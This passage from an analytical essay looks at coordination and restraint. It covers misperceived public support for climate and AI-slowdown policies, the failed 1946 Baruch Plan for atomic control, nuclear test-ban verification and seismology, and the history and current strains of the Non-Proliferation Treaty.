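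Even if people respond to what they expect of others, a correction may change few decisions. Raising someone's estimate of how many people will give from 43% to 69% should change their mind if they will give when half the population does, but not if they need 80% or would make the same choice whatever others did. Where free riding is possible, learning that more people will contribute than expected can even be a reason to leave the work to them. Andre and colleagues mention research suggesting that this sometimes happens with protests, and offer it as one reason their messages did not clearly increase activism.

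### Whether hopelessness reduces effort

People can believe that others are willing to act and still expect their joint effort to fail. Psychologists use "group efficacy" to mean the belief that a group can achieve its aim by acting together. Fatalism is the belief that nothing anyone does will change the outcome.

In *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) combined the results of earlier studies and found a medium-sized link between collective action and group efficacy, the belief that a group can achieve its goals by acting together. The link was weaker when people faced a lasting disadvantage, such as discrimination, than when they had a particular grievance. Many studies of this link measure belief and participation in the same people at the same time, so they cannot rule out that taking part makes people hopeful, or that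 people who stay at home call the cause lost to justify themselves.

Experiments that make people more pessimistic provide better evidence. In one, published in 2014 and described by Barnfield and colleagues, Bolsen and others falsely told Americans that only a small minority of the public believed in human-caused climate change and would consider steps such as driving smaller cars, travelling less or supporting a tax on emissions. Those who read this expected action to achieve less and were less willing to act. Telling people that a majority would consider such steps often had no effect. It may be easier to discourage people than to encourage them. If so, a confident claim that nobody will cooperate could do damage that a later correction doesn't repair.

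Beliefs about other countries can matter too. Barnfield and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Mildenberger and Tingley, in which Americans became more supportive of a climate accord with China after learning that 98% of Chinese people believed global warming was happening. The Americans may have inferred that the Chinese public would also support the accord. But expressing support in a survey required no sacrifice, and the Chinese government's intentions matter more to such an accord than its citizens' beliefs.

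Pessimism can also change what people want. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) studied how people react to an outcome that seems likely to happen whatever they do. Before the 2000 US presidential election, they gave people different forecasts of the result and asked how desirable a victory for George W. Bush or Al Gore would be. When a candidate's victory seemed more likely, both his supporters and his opponents rated it more desirable, while people with no party preference did not. Students reacted similarly to the prospect of a large change in their tuition fees.

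Because the researchers varied the forecasts, the ratings show that expecting an outcome made people like it more, not just that people expect what they already like. A race to build a dangerous technology might similarly become more acceptable once people think nobody can stop it. That is a large extrapolation from these experiments, though, because people can live with a president or a fee they dislike, and it is harder to see anything good in a catastrophe.

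### What politicians believe about voters

Mistaken guesses about other people do more harm when lawmakers make them. A politician can lose office for proposing an unpopular tax, whereas a citizen who gives to a climate charity risks only a little money. Politicians who overestimate the opposition may drop a good policy that would not have lost them votes.

For *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain* (2026), Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues wrote to 6,074 German politicians and received 1,599 replies, some possibly from staff. The respondents greatly underestimated public acceptance of climate taxes and laws, but not of information campaigns, which require much less of voters. Their average guess of the share of Germans who would give 1% of their income to climate action was 29 percentage points below the share who said they would in a representative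 online survey, and 56 points below the German result in the global survey by Andre, Boneva, Chopra and Falk.

The politicians' guess is the same in both comparisons, so the two public samples must have differed by 27 points on the same question. One sample answered online, and the other answered by telephone in an earlier poll. Some people may give more generous answers to an interviewer. Politicians were too pessimistic by either measure, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how and when researchers question the public. The same caution applies to the worldwide figure of 69%.

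People who attend international negotiations make similar errors. *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute* (Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti, 2025) reports a survey of 191 people at the assembly's 2024 meeting. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford social scientists find policymakers underestimate public support for climate action*, the policymakers among them estimated that 37% of people worldwide were willing to contribute to climate action, while the global survey had found 69%.

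Correcting politicians may achieve more than correcting the public. Sevincer and colleagues cite research suggesting that politicians adjust their positions when they receive credible information about what their voters think. But some of the politicians' apparent pessimism may be sound judgement. Far more of Tiede's participants promised money than gave it, and a politician has to predict how voters will behave when they have to pay. If politicians were predicting that behaviour when they answered, comparing their guesses with what people tell pollsters overstates their error.

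### Public opinion on the speed of AI

The AP-NORC Center, a joint polling project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 US adults in September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

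Other polls from 2026 had similar results. In a February poll by the Pew Research Center, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 2% said too slowly, and 16% were not sure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% said too quickly and 2% said too slowly. Some of the variation between polls may be due to differences in the answer options.

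Americans also put control of AI ahead of competition. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which is President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. It is easy to agree with a "careful" approach, though, and some of those voters may have had testing in mind rather than delay.

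These answers show that many people dislike a race, but not what they would do if the other side kept racing. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a slowdown that China doesn't join. To find out, pollsters would have to ask separately about restraint by the United States alone and restraint by both countries.

The questions also don't cover whether anyone could slow AI down or how many other Americans want that, so they cannot reveal a perception gap like the one on climate policy. The studies of German politicians and UN delegates cannot show that officials misjudge the public on AI either. Officials could easily underestimate a view held by nearly two-thirds of people and a majority in both parties, but polls on AI's speed are frequent and make headlines, which should make that mistake less likely.

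People may also doubt that anyone will act on their concern. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes a public that is anxious about AI but sees its expansion as "all but inevitable". That is an analyst's reading of several polls, and people who expect AI to spread may still believe that governments could slow it. If the reading is right, a sense of inevitability has not made most Americans content with the pace, although the experiment on the 2000 election suggested it might. It may still have weakened their support for particular limits, but these polls do not test that. An experiment could test it by giving randomly chosen people evidence that a slowdown is feasible, giving others evidence that it is not, and asking both groups which limits they support.

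## The failed plan for international control of atomic energy, 1946

In June 1946, ten months after an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, the United States, the only country with atomic weapons, formally offered to give them up. An international body would take over the world's uranium and the plants that turned it into bomb material, and the United States would then dispose of its bombs. Many countries discussed the offer at the United Nations. It could work only if the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted the terms, and it had failed by the end of the year.

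### How control became official policy

In 1944, when the bomb was still secret, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Roosevelt and Churchill of a coming arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace what followed, with later technologies such as AI in mind. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control. The Soviet Union agreed in December to a UN commission on the subject, which the General Assembly created in January 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this speed to fear of a war that would wipe out cities, a sense after the world war that ordinary politics had failed, and lobbying by the scientists who had built the bomb.

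Some officials changed their minds about what the bomb could achieve. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise before the United States shared anything. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he still hoped for that change but no longer thought the bomb could bring it about. Secretary of State James Byrnes turned to cooperation after finding that the bomb gave him no leverage in talks with the Soviets. He also wanted to keep atomic policy within his own department, and in January 1946 he set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study controls.

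Acheson's committee appointed five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and three company executives. Their plan appeared in March as Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. At first the consultants found the problem so daunting that they meant only to list options, without recommending any. After a month of studying mines, reactors and bomb plants, they agreed unanimously on a plan, and they believed that others who studied the facts would grow more hopeful too. But they had studied whether control could work, and left negotiators to find out whether other countries would accept it.

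### Owning the dangerous plants

Barnard and colleagues began with, but rejected, the obvious plan of letting each country run its own atomic industry, having it promise not to build bombs, and sending inspectors to check. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium produces plutonium whether its owner wants electricity or weapons, so inspectors would have to work out what the owner intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and track where scientists worked. Able engineers would not want such a job, and the host country would resent the inspectors. An agency that only policed others would also fall behind the technology and might not recognise a new kind of plant.

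The consultants proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations do all the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, operate the plants that made bomb material, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and build some kinds of power station with fuel leased from the Authority.

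Under this arrangement a national uranium mine would be illegal whatever its purpose, so its existence alone would be a "red light", and nobody would need to prove that the uranium was going into bombs. Inspectors can verify a complete ban on an activity much more easily than they can tell lawful and unlawful versions of it apart. The scheme was practical because no chain reaction could start without uranium and rich deposits were rare. Anyone running a secret bomb programme would have to hide every step, starting with the mine, from an Authority whose own staff did the same work every day.

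A country could still seize the Authority's plants on its territory, and the consultants did not expect a token UN guard to stop it. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries so that the others would have their own facilities to respond with. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the UN, estimated that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

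International ownership therefore offered warning more than prevention, but warning can make restraint worth the risk. If warning raised the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 0.5 in the assurance game described earlier, the probability a country must assign to the other's restraint before restraining itself would fall from one half to one third.

Part of the plan rested on doubtful science. The consultants considered national power stations safe if the Authority "denatured" their fuel by mixing in another isotope so that it could produce power but not readily explode. Critics questioned this at once, and the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) describes a meeting of Manhattan Project scientists to review how much safety denaturing gave. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the idea was highly speculative and that history has not supported it. Without denaturing, the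 Authority would also have had to run or closely guard these stations, which the consultants had expected to supply about half of all atomic power. The ban on national uranium mining did not depend on denaturing.

Ownership by the Authority also required access. Its geologists would need the right to return to any region as knowledge improved, and its staff would run mines and plants inside the Soviet Union. Although the plan called for fewer inspectors, it would have given foreigners much more control.

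### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan. He kept the Authority but wanted to leave more mining and refining to private industry, and he added penalties. In his speech of 14 June, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such punishment, so Baruch wanted them to give up the veto in atomic matters.

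Several Americans, including Acheson and Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace, thought the demand to remove the Security Council veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Council decided. The critics were right that removing the veto would do little more to deter a country determined to cheat. But the Soviet Union still had reason to object, because the United States and its allies dominated the Council. Without a veto to stop them, they could have authorised force against the Soviet Union on the basis of a disputed accusation.

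Baruch also proposed that the United States stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its full production knowledge only when the control system was working and the penalties were in place. The consultants had left open when bomb production should stop. They had also reassured Americans that the country would keep atomic facilities on its own soil throughout the transition, and so would be well placed if the plan collapsed. The United States would have disarmed late under either version, but Baruch made the delay a condition.

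Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order five days later. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he proposed a treaty under which countries would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months, with no inspection. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Truman refused to "throw away our gun" on those terms.

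According to a press report in Papers Past, *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko defended the omission in July by arguing that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, had a good answer, according to another Papers Past report, *Soviet’s Proposal*. He pointed out that thirty countries had signed a 1925 protocol against the use of gas and bacteria in war, and all the major states had gone on researching both.

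### Who would be exposed at each stage

The table follows the order of the American proposals, with the Soviet alternative in the last row.

| Step | What the United States would give up | What the Soviet Union would give up | If the agreement then collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | Some theoretical knowledge | Nothing | A rival five years from a bomb might save up to a year |
| International control of uranium | Control of its uranium, on an agreed schedule | Secrecy about its deposits, and its independent supply | The United States would still have bombs, and would know more about Soviet targets |
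| International plants in several countries | Its monopoly of plants and know-how | Any dangerous plants of its own | Several countries would have plants to seize, and the United States might still have bombs |
| Disposal of bombs | Its bombs | Nothing more | A country that seized a plant might have a bomb within a year |
| *Soviet plan:* ban, with all bombs destroyed in three months | Its bombs | The right to build bombs, on its word alone | The United States could rebuild its bombs, but might not know what the Soviet Union had built |

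The UN resolution that created the commission called for progress by stages, so that success at each would build confidence for the next. This approach works best when both sides risk about the same amount at each stage. Under the 1946 plan, the Soviet Union would have lost its main protection near the beginning, while the United States would have kept its own until near the end.

Wallace made this point to Truman in July, in a letter that Zaidi and Dafoe quote. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The Soviets could not take the information back if the Americans then withdrew. A survey of Soviet mines and plants would also help anyone planning to bomb them, and several American generals and commentators did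 argue for preventive war during the years of the US atomic monopoly.

The order of steps the Soviets proposed would have exposed the Americans instead. The Americans were rapidly demobilising and counted on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe. Under Gromyko's treaty they would have destroyed their bombs with no way to tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

One conceivable compromise was for the United States to stop making bombs when the uranium survey began, while keeping the few it had. The consultants' plan allowed for this, but Baruch's conditions ruled it out.

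### What each side thought it would lose

How much the United States would give up by accepting international control depended on how long its monopoly would otherwise last. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. From November 1945, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. It tested one in August 1949, less than four years later.

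Groves's estimate prevailed partly because few people could check it. It relied on a secret American effort to buy up the world's uranium, and he could dismiss those who disagreed as uninformed. Secrecy also hid how few bombs the United States had. One military plan from January 1946 assumed 196 when the true number was about seven, and in 1947 Truman was shocked to learn how small the stockpile was.

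American officials overestimated how large their advantage was and how long it would last. Such errors make racing look more rewarding, and can make an assurance game look like a prisoner's dilemma. But better information might not have led to restraint, because a government that learns its lead is small may build faster. The United States responded to the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by developing the hydrogen bomb.

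Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, and international control would have stopped it while the United States still had atomic bombs. He also opposed foreign inspection on Soviet territory. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any controlling organisation would probably be American in practice. This was a serious problem for the consultants' central idea, because international ownership can spare states from having to trust one another only if they trust the owner.

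Mistrust grew during the talks. News of Soviet atomic spying broke in February 1946, and disputes over Iran and Turkey helped persuade Truman that concessions would not work. The abrupt end of American wartime aid may already have hardened Soviet attitudes. Both countries continued their bomb programmes throughout the negotiations.

### A late concession and the vote

The Soviet position moved in the autumn, at least on paper. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Skobeltsyn warned in October that his government appeared to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November the foreign minister, Molotov (1946), in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]*, reported that the American press was attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control, and he suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

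Two days later Stalin (1946) agreed in *Telegram of the President of the Council of Ministers of the USSR*. He wrote that inspection of a ban on atomic weapons "may and should be permanent", but that inspection of cuts in other arms should end once countries had made them, because after that it "is not favourable for us". In December a committee of the whole General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on arms reduction that used most of Molotov's wording.

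The cables show that Stalin, in a message not meant for foreigners, could accept permanent inspection in principle, but they do not establish that he would have let inspectors into Soviet plants. Molotov gave bad publicity as the reason for the change, and placing the inspectors under the Security Council would probably have left them subject to a Soviet veto.

At the end of December the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Truman, in his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". But the United States needed Soviet consent most of all. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the plan was effectively dead by early 1947.

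### Whether agreement was ever possible

Historians and officials still disagree about whether the United States made its offer sincerely. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presents it as an early and serious attempt at control. That is a fair description of the consultants' work, but less so of the negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda, so that the Soviet Union would take the blame for failure. In their account, Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions, because it expected the United States to stay ahead for decades.

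A sincere offer might have failed too. The Wilson Center quotes Gromyko's judgement, forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb and that he "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". A credible American offer to disarm might have changed Stalin's mind if he wanted the bomb because he expected the Americans to keep theirs, but not if he wanted it whatever they did. The United States never made such an offer. Stalin's crash programme and his hostility to foreign inspectors suggest that he would have gone on building in secret, but the evidence about his intentions is thin.

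Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. They think better-informed and better-organised policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and that success would have required very different circumstances, such as two equally armed superpowers or Stalin's death in 1945. They caution that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Even so, people who thought the agreement hopeless in 1946 were probably right.

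The plan failed even though the problem had received serious attention. Fear of atomic war and the prestige of the scientists had brought a radical proposal to the United Nations within a year, and the consultants had worked out a plausible way to detect violations. But neither gave the American and Soviet governments a reason to prefer joint restraint to having their own bombs. The plan also required both foreign control of a strategic industry and complete disarmament by the only country that had atomic weapons. Later nuclear agreements required much less, and some succeeded.

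## Nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons

A ban on nuclear tests would let governments keep their bombs and the plants that made them, and would stop only the explosions they used to develop new designs. In the late 1950s only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had to agree, because no other country had tested a bomb.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all faced public alarm about radioactive fallout, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. The United States had another reason to stop testing. In April 1958 a government panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that further testing by both sides would quickly erode the American lead. But American officials feared that the Soviet Union, a closed society, would go on testing in secret, and Soviet officials feared that foreign inspectors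 would spy.

### The Geneva experts and the earthquake problem

In July 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts, to study how countries could detect violations of a test ban. As Richards and Zavales recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), the Soviet government saw the meeting as a formality before a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

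Tests in the air or the sea were easy to detect from sound, radio waves or radioactive debris. A deep underground test could be detected only from its seismic waves, which look much like those of an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so it should first move the ground up at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should first move it down at some of them. The experts planned to use this difference, although they had data from only one fully contained underground explosion, the 1957 Rainier test, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT).

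The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 posts. The conference settled on a British design of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, meant to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. That left an estimated 20 to 100 unexplained events a year. The West wanted to inspect all of them, while the Soviet Union wanted to decide case by case and have a veto.

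The agreement lasted about four months. In January 1959 the Americans reported that their latest underground tests had produced weaker signals than expected, which meant that many more earthquakes would resemble a bomb of any given size. They now thought the Geneva system would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton test. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

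Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could make its signal up to 300 times weaker. Another American panel thought a tenfold reduction was more likely. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to evade it. Bethe, who helped present the theory to them, later wrote that it implied the Soviets were capable of cheating on "a massive scale".

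Meanwhile, the three countries had stopped testing during the negotiations. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a long series of tests that it had obviously been preparing for some time. The American government had not even let its weapons laboratories buy cable, in case that looked like preparation for a test. The United States managed a small underground test two weeks later, but Bethe concluded that the Soviet Union had made sizeable gains. As critics had warned, relying on an unmonitored promise had put the more scrupulous side at a disadvantage.

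### Vela and the number of inspections

The dispute over earthquakes also led to much more funding for seismology. American seismology had been receiving about $0.7 million a year in national funding. In 1959 an expert panel recommended $18 million a year for better instruments and research, and the government spent roughly that. The resulting programme, Vela, set up about 125 stations with standard instruments around the world. According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, records from different stations had been hard to compare because their instruments had different frequencies and ranges.

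Better records reduced the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes of magnitude 4.75 or more from 100 a year to about 40. By August 1962 American officials expected only 10 to 15 of these to remain unidentified. But seismologists estimated the depth of one American test at 130 km when it was really 350 metres, an error that would have exempted it from inspection under the rules the Soviet Union had proposed.

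The two sides also moved closer on the number of inspections. In March 1963, Kennedy said that the Soviet Union now accepted the principle of inspections and that the two sides were arguing over "whether we will have seven or three" (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

| Date | Inspections a year in the Soviet Union: American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | 20 | No quota |
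| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| March 1963 | 7 | 3 |

In 1960 the Americans thought that inspecting 30% of unidentified events would deter cheating, which meant about 20 inspections a year. By 1963 Vela had reduced the number of unidentified events to 10 to 15 a year, so the three inspections the Soviets offered would cover 20–30% of them, and seven would cover 47–70%. The Soviet offer therefore nearly met the American standard of 1960. However, the 1960 proposal would have banned underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, while the ban under discussion in 1963 included smaller tests, which many more earthquakes resemble.

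The 1960 proposal to limit underground tests to magnitude 4.75 was also better for the United States than its negotiators knew. They converted magnitude *m* into explosive yield *Y*, in kilotons, with the formula *m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*, so they took the limit to be about 19 kilotons. At the main site where the Soviet Union later tested, the relation was *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, which gives a limit of about 2.5 kilotons. The proposal would therefore have held Soviet underground tests to about an eighth of the size the Americans expected. The Soviet Union accepted the magnitude limit in March 1960, provided that both sides also suspended smaller tests.

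Even if the two governments had agreed on how many inspections to allow, they might still not have secured a treaty. Two-thirds of the US Senate had to approve, and a comprehensive ban apparently lacked that support. Teller, a physicist who promoted nuclear weapons development, told influential Republicans that the Soviet terms amounted to an unpoliced moratorium. His argument was persuasive because the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961 after an earlier moratorium.

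In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, for the first time without also demanding a halt to underground tests. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made the American and Soviet governments more willing to compromise. Negotiators finished the text in ten days. The treaty required no inspections, because each side could detect the banned tests with its own equipment from outside the other's territory. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, after President Kennedy had promised the military chiefs an extensive programme of underground tests.

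The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

Seismologists found a reliable way to identify underground tests just too late for the negotiators. They discovered that earthquakes produce much larger surface waves than explosions whose other seismic waves are the same size. By the late 1960s the United States could monitor underground tests as well as it had wanted to in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network would have made monitoring about ten times better still. People who thought a comprehensive ban unverifiable in 1963 had wrongly assumed that the problem of identifying tests was permanent.

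Better detection of nuclear tests gave governments more agreements to choose from. If they can detect only tests above 20 kilotons, they can police a ban only above that size, and each improvement in detection makes a stricter limit workable. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. Despite better detection, governments did not agree on a complete ban until after the Cold War, because the armed forces and weapons laboratories still wanted to test.

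### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

In 1996, the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, which gives each of them a veto. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) lists nine that have not ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have only signed, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Even if each of the 44 had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 10%.

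Governments built the monitoring network anyway. According to the CTBTO (2026), which runs it, 307 of the planned 337 facilities now operate. They detect waves in the ground, sea and air and sample for radioactive particles. They can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. That threshold is a tenth of the one the Geneva experts hoped for in 1958 and about 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The network detected all six North Korean tests.

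The member states receive the data too, so a country with no seismologists of its own does not have to rely on American or Russian claims. A ban on tests above 500 tonnes could therefore be enforced today without inspectors, at least against a country that did not try to hide its tests in cavities. The treaty bans tests of any size, but enforcing it below 500 tonnes depends on inspections that cannot begin until the treaty is in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia, the organisation's head told Kommersant in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026).

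A dispute in 2026 showed why inspections still matter. In February the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test near its old site at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020, and of muffling it in a cavity, the method Latter described in 1959. The network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, but they were far too weak for the CTBTO to determine their cause. They were also more than 100 km from the northern edge of the site, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests*. China denied the charge. An inspection soon after the event might have settled the matter. Without one, the United States can go on believing that China cheated, and China can go on believing that the United States wants a pretext.

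Both beliefs make renewed testing more likely. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, and said it would test if the United States did. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. At first it was unclear whether he meant explosions or missile flights, but American officials later accused Russia as well as China of secret nuclear tests. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (October 2026) noted that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations and that no state was openly violating the ban. It proposed that nuclear-armed states agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites to show that they are complying, which they could do without waiting for nine ratifications.

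### Kennedy's forecast and the present number

Kennedy wanted a test ban partly to stop more countries from getting the bomb. At the same news conference in March 1963, he said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be "10 nuclear powers instead of 4" by 1970 and "15 or 20" by 1975. He imagined a president in the 1970s facing "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with nuclear weapons.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons in 2026, fewer than he feared would have them by 1970. They are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having them.

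Kennedy was forecasting what might happen "unless we are successful" in the test ban talks, and because he was arguing for a treaty, he had a reason to stress the danger. The talks only partly succeeded, but by 1975 just two more countries, China and India, had joined the four nuclear powers by testing a device. Israel probably had untested weapons by then. Kennedy seems to have overestimated how much depended on testing. A country can build a simple bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the design it dropped on Hiroshima and as South Africa later did with six weapons.

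Kennedy admitted that his hopes for a test ban were "somewhat dimmed", but said he kept working on it because of the danger that nuclear weapons would spread. A forecast of disaster can make people work harder to prevent it if they believe the outcome still depends on them.

### What the 1968 treaty offered

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, allowed the five countries that had tested before 1967 to keep their weapons, and every other member promised not to acquire any. For many countries this was an assurance game. Argentina and Brazil, for example, had more to fear from a regional arms race than from going without the bomb, but each would have been uneasy if the other had built one.

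Safeguards gave such rivals reason for confidence. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members do not divert material from civilian plants into weapons. The American plan of 1946 had rejected such inspections, but governments were willing to accept them.

Alliances made it less risky for countries to forgo nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan faced nuclear-armed neighbours, but the United States had promised to defend them, so they could forgo these weapons with less confidence that others would do the same. India, Pakistan and Israel had hostile neighbours and no comparable guarantee, and none of them joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

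The treaty also gave members a right to civil nuclear technology, which many of them wanted for electricity and research. In return, the five nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. They have never come close to fulfilling this promise, and other members have long complained about it.

The United States and the Soviet Union both stood to lose from the further spread of nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders particularly feared a West German bomb, and American leaders feared that an ally with its own weapons could draw them into a nuclear war. In August 1967 the two countries submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Coordination among more than a hundred countries therefore began with an agreement between two, each of which could pressure its own allies.

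### How much the treaty itself achieved

Some scholars doubt that there was much spread to prevent. Kennedy's figures resemble a count of countries that could build a bomb, and most of those never tried. The political scientist Jacques Hymans (2006) argued that few national leaders have ever wanted a bomb enough to take such a drastic step. Canada helped develop the first atomic bombs and could have built its own, but long before 1968 it chose not to.

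Difficulty and risk explain some of the restraint too. A weapons programme takes years, uses scarce engineers and may provoke an attack before it produces anything. Libya tried for decades and never got close. But the difficulty was partly a result of policy, because supplier countries restricted exports of sensitive equipment, especially after India used a Canadian-supplied reactor to make plutonium for its 1974 test.

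American pressure stopped other programmes. In the 1970s the United States threatened to withdraw support that South Korea and Taiwan depended on for their security, and both backed down. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while it was still pursuing a weapon, so the threat mattered more there than the treaty. Coercion works less well on countries that depend less on the country threatening them, which may be why it failed with Pakistan and North Korea.

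These explanations make it hard to measure the treaty's own effect. Countries that did not want the bomb were the most willing to promise not to build it, so members would have built fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty had done nothing. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this by estimating how inclined each country already was to join such treaties. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their estimates depend on how well they could measure governments' prior intentions, but the result makes it less plausible that the treaty merely recorded decisions governments had already made.

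The treaty probably helped most by strengthening the other causes. Its inspections made it easier for the United States to learn of a secret programme and to persuade others to punish it. A government with no interest in the bomb also had less reason to reconsider when it could see that its neighbours were not pursuing it either. Neither effect required the treaty, though. Argentina and Brazil set up inspections of each other's nuclear plants in 1991, several years before either joined.

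### Violations, withdrawals and the strains of 2025 and 2026

A few members have cheated. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at sites near those they had been visiting. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access to places a country has not declared. Libya gave up its secret programme in 2003. North Korea, the only country that has left the treaty, announced its withdrawal the same year and first tested a bomb in 2006.

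Iran may also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board found in June 2025 that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month and attacked Iran again in 2026. In November, members of Iran's parliament debated leaving the treaty (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Ten days later, the head of a parliamentary committee said that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the country's leaders (RIA Novosti, *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 2026).

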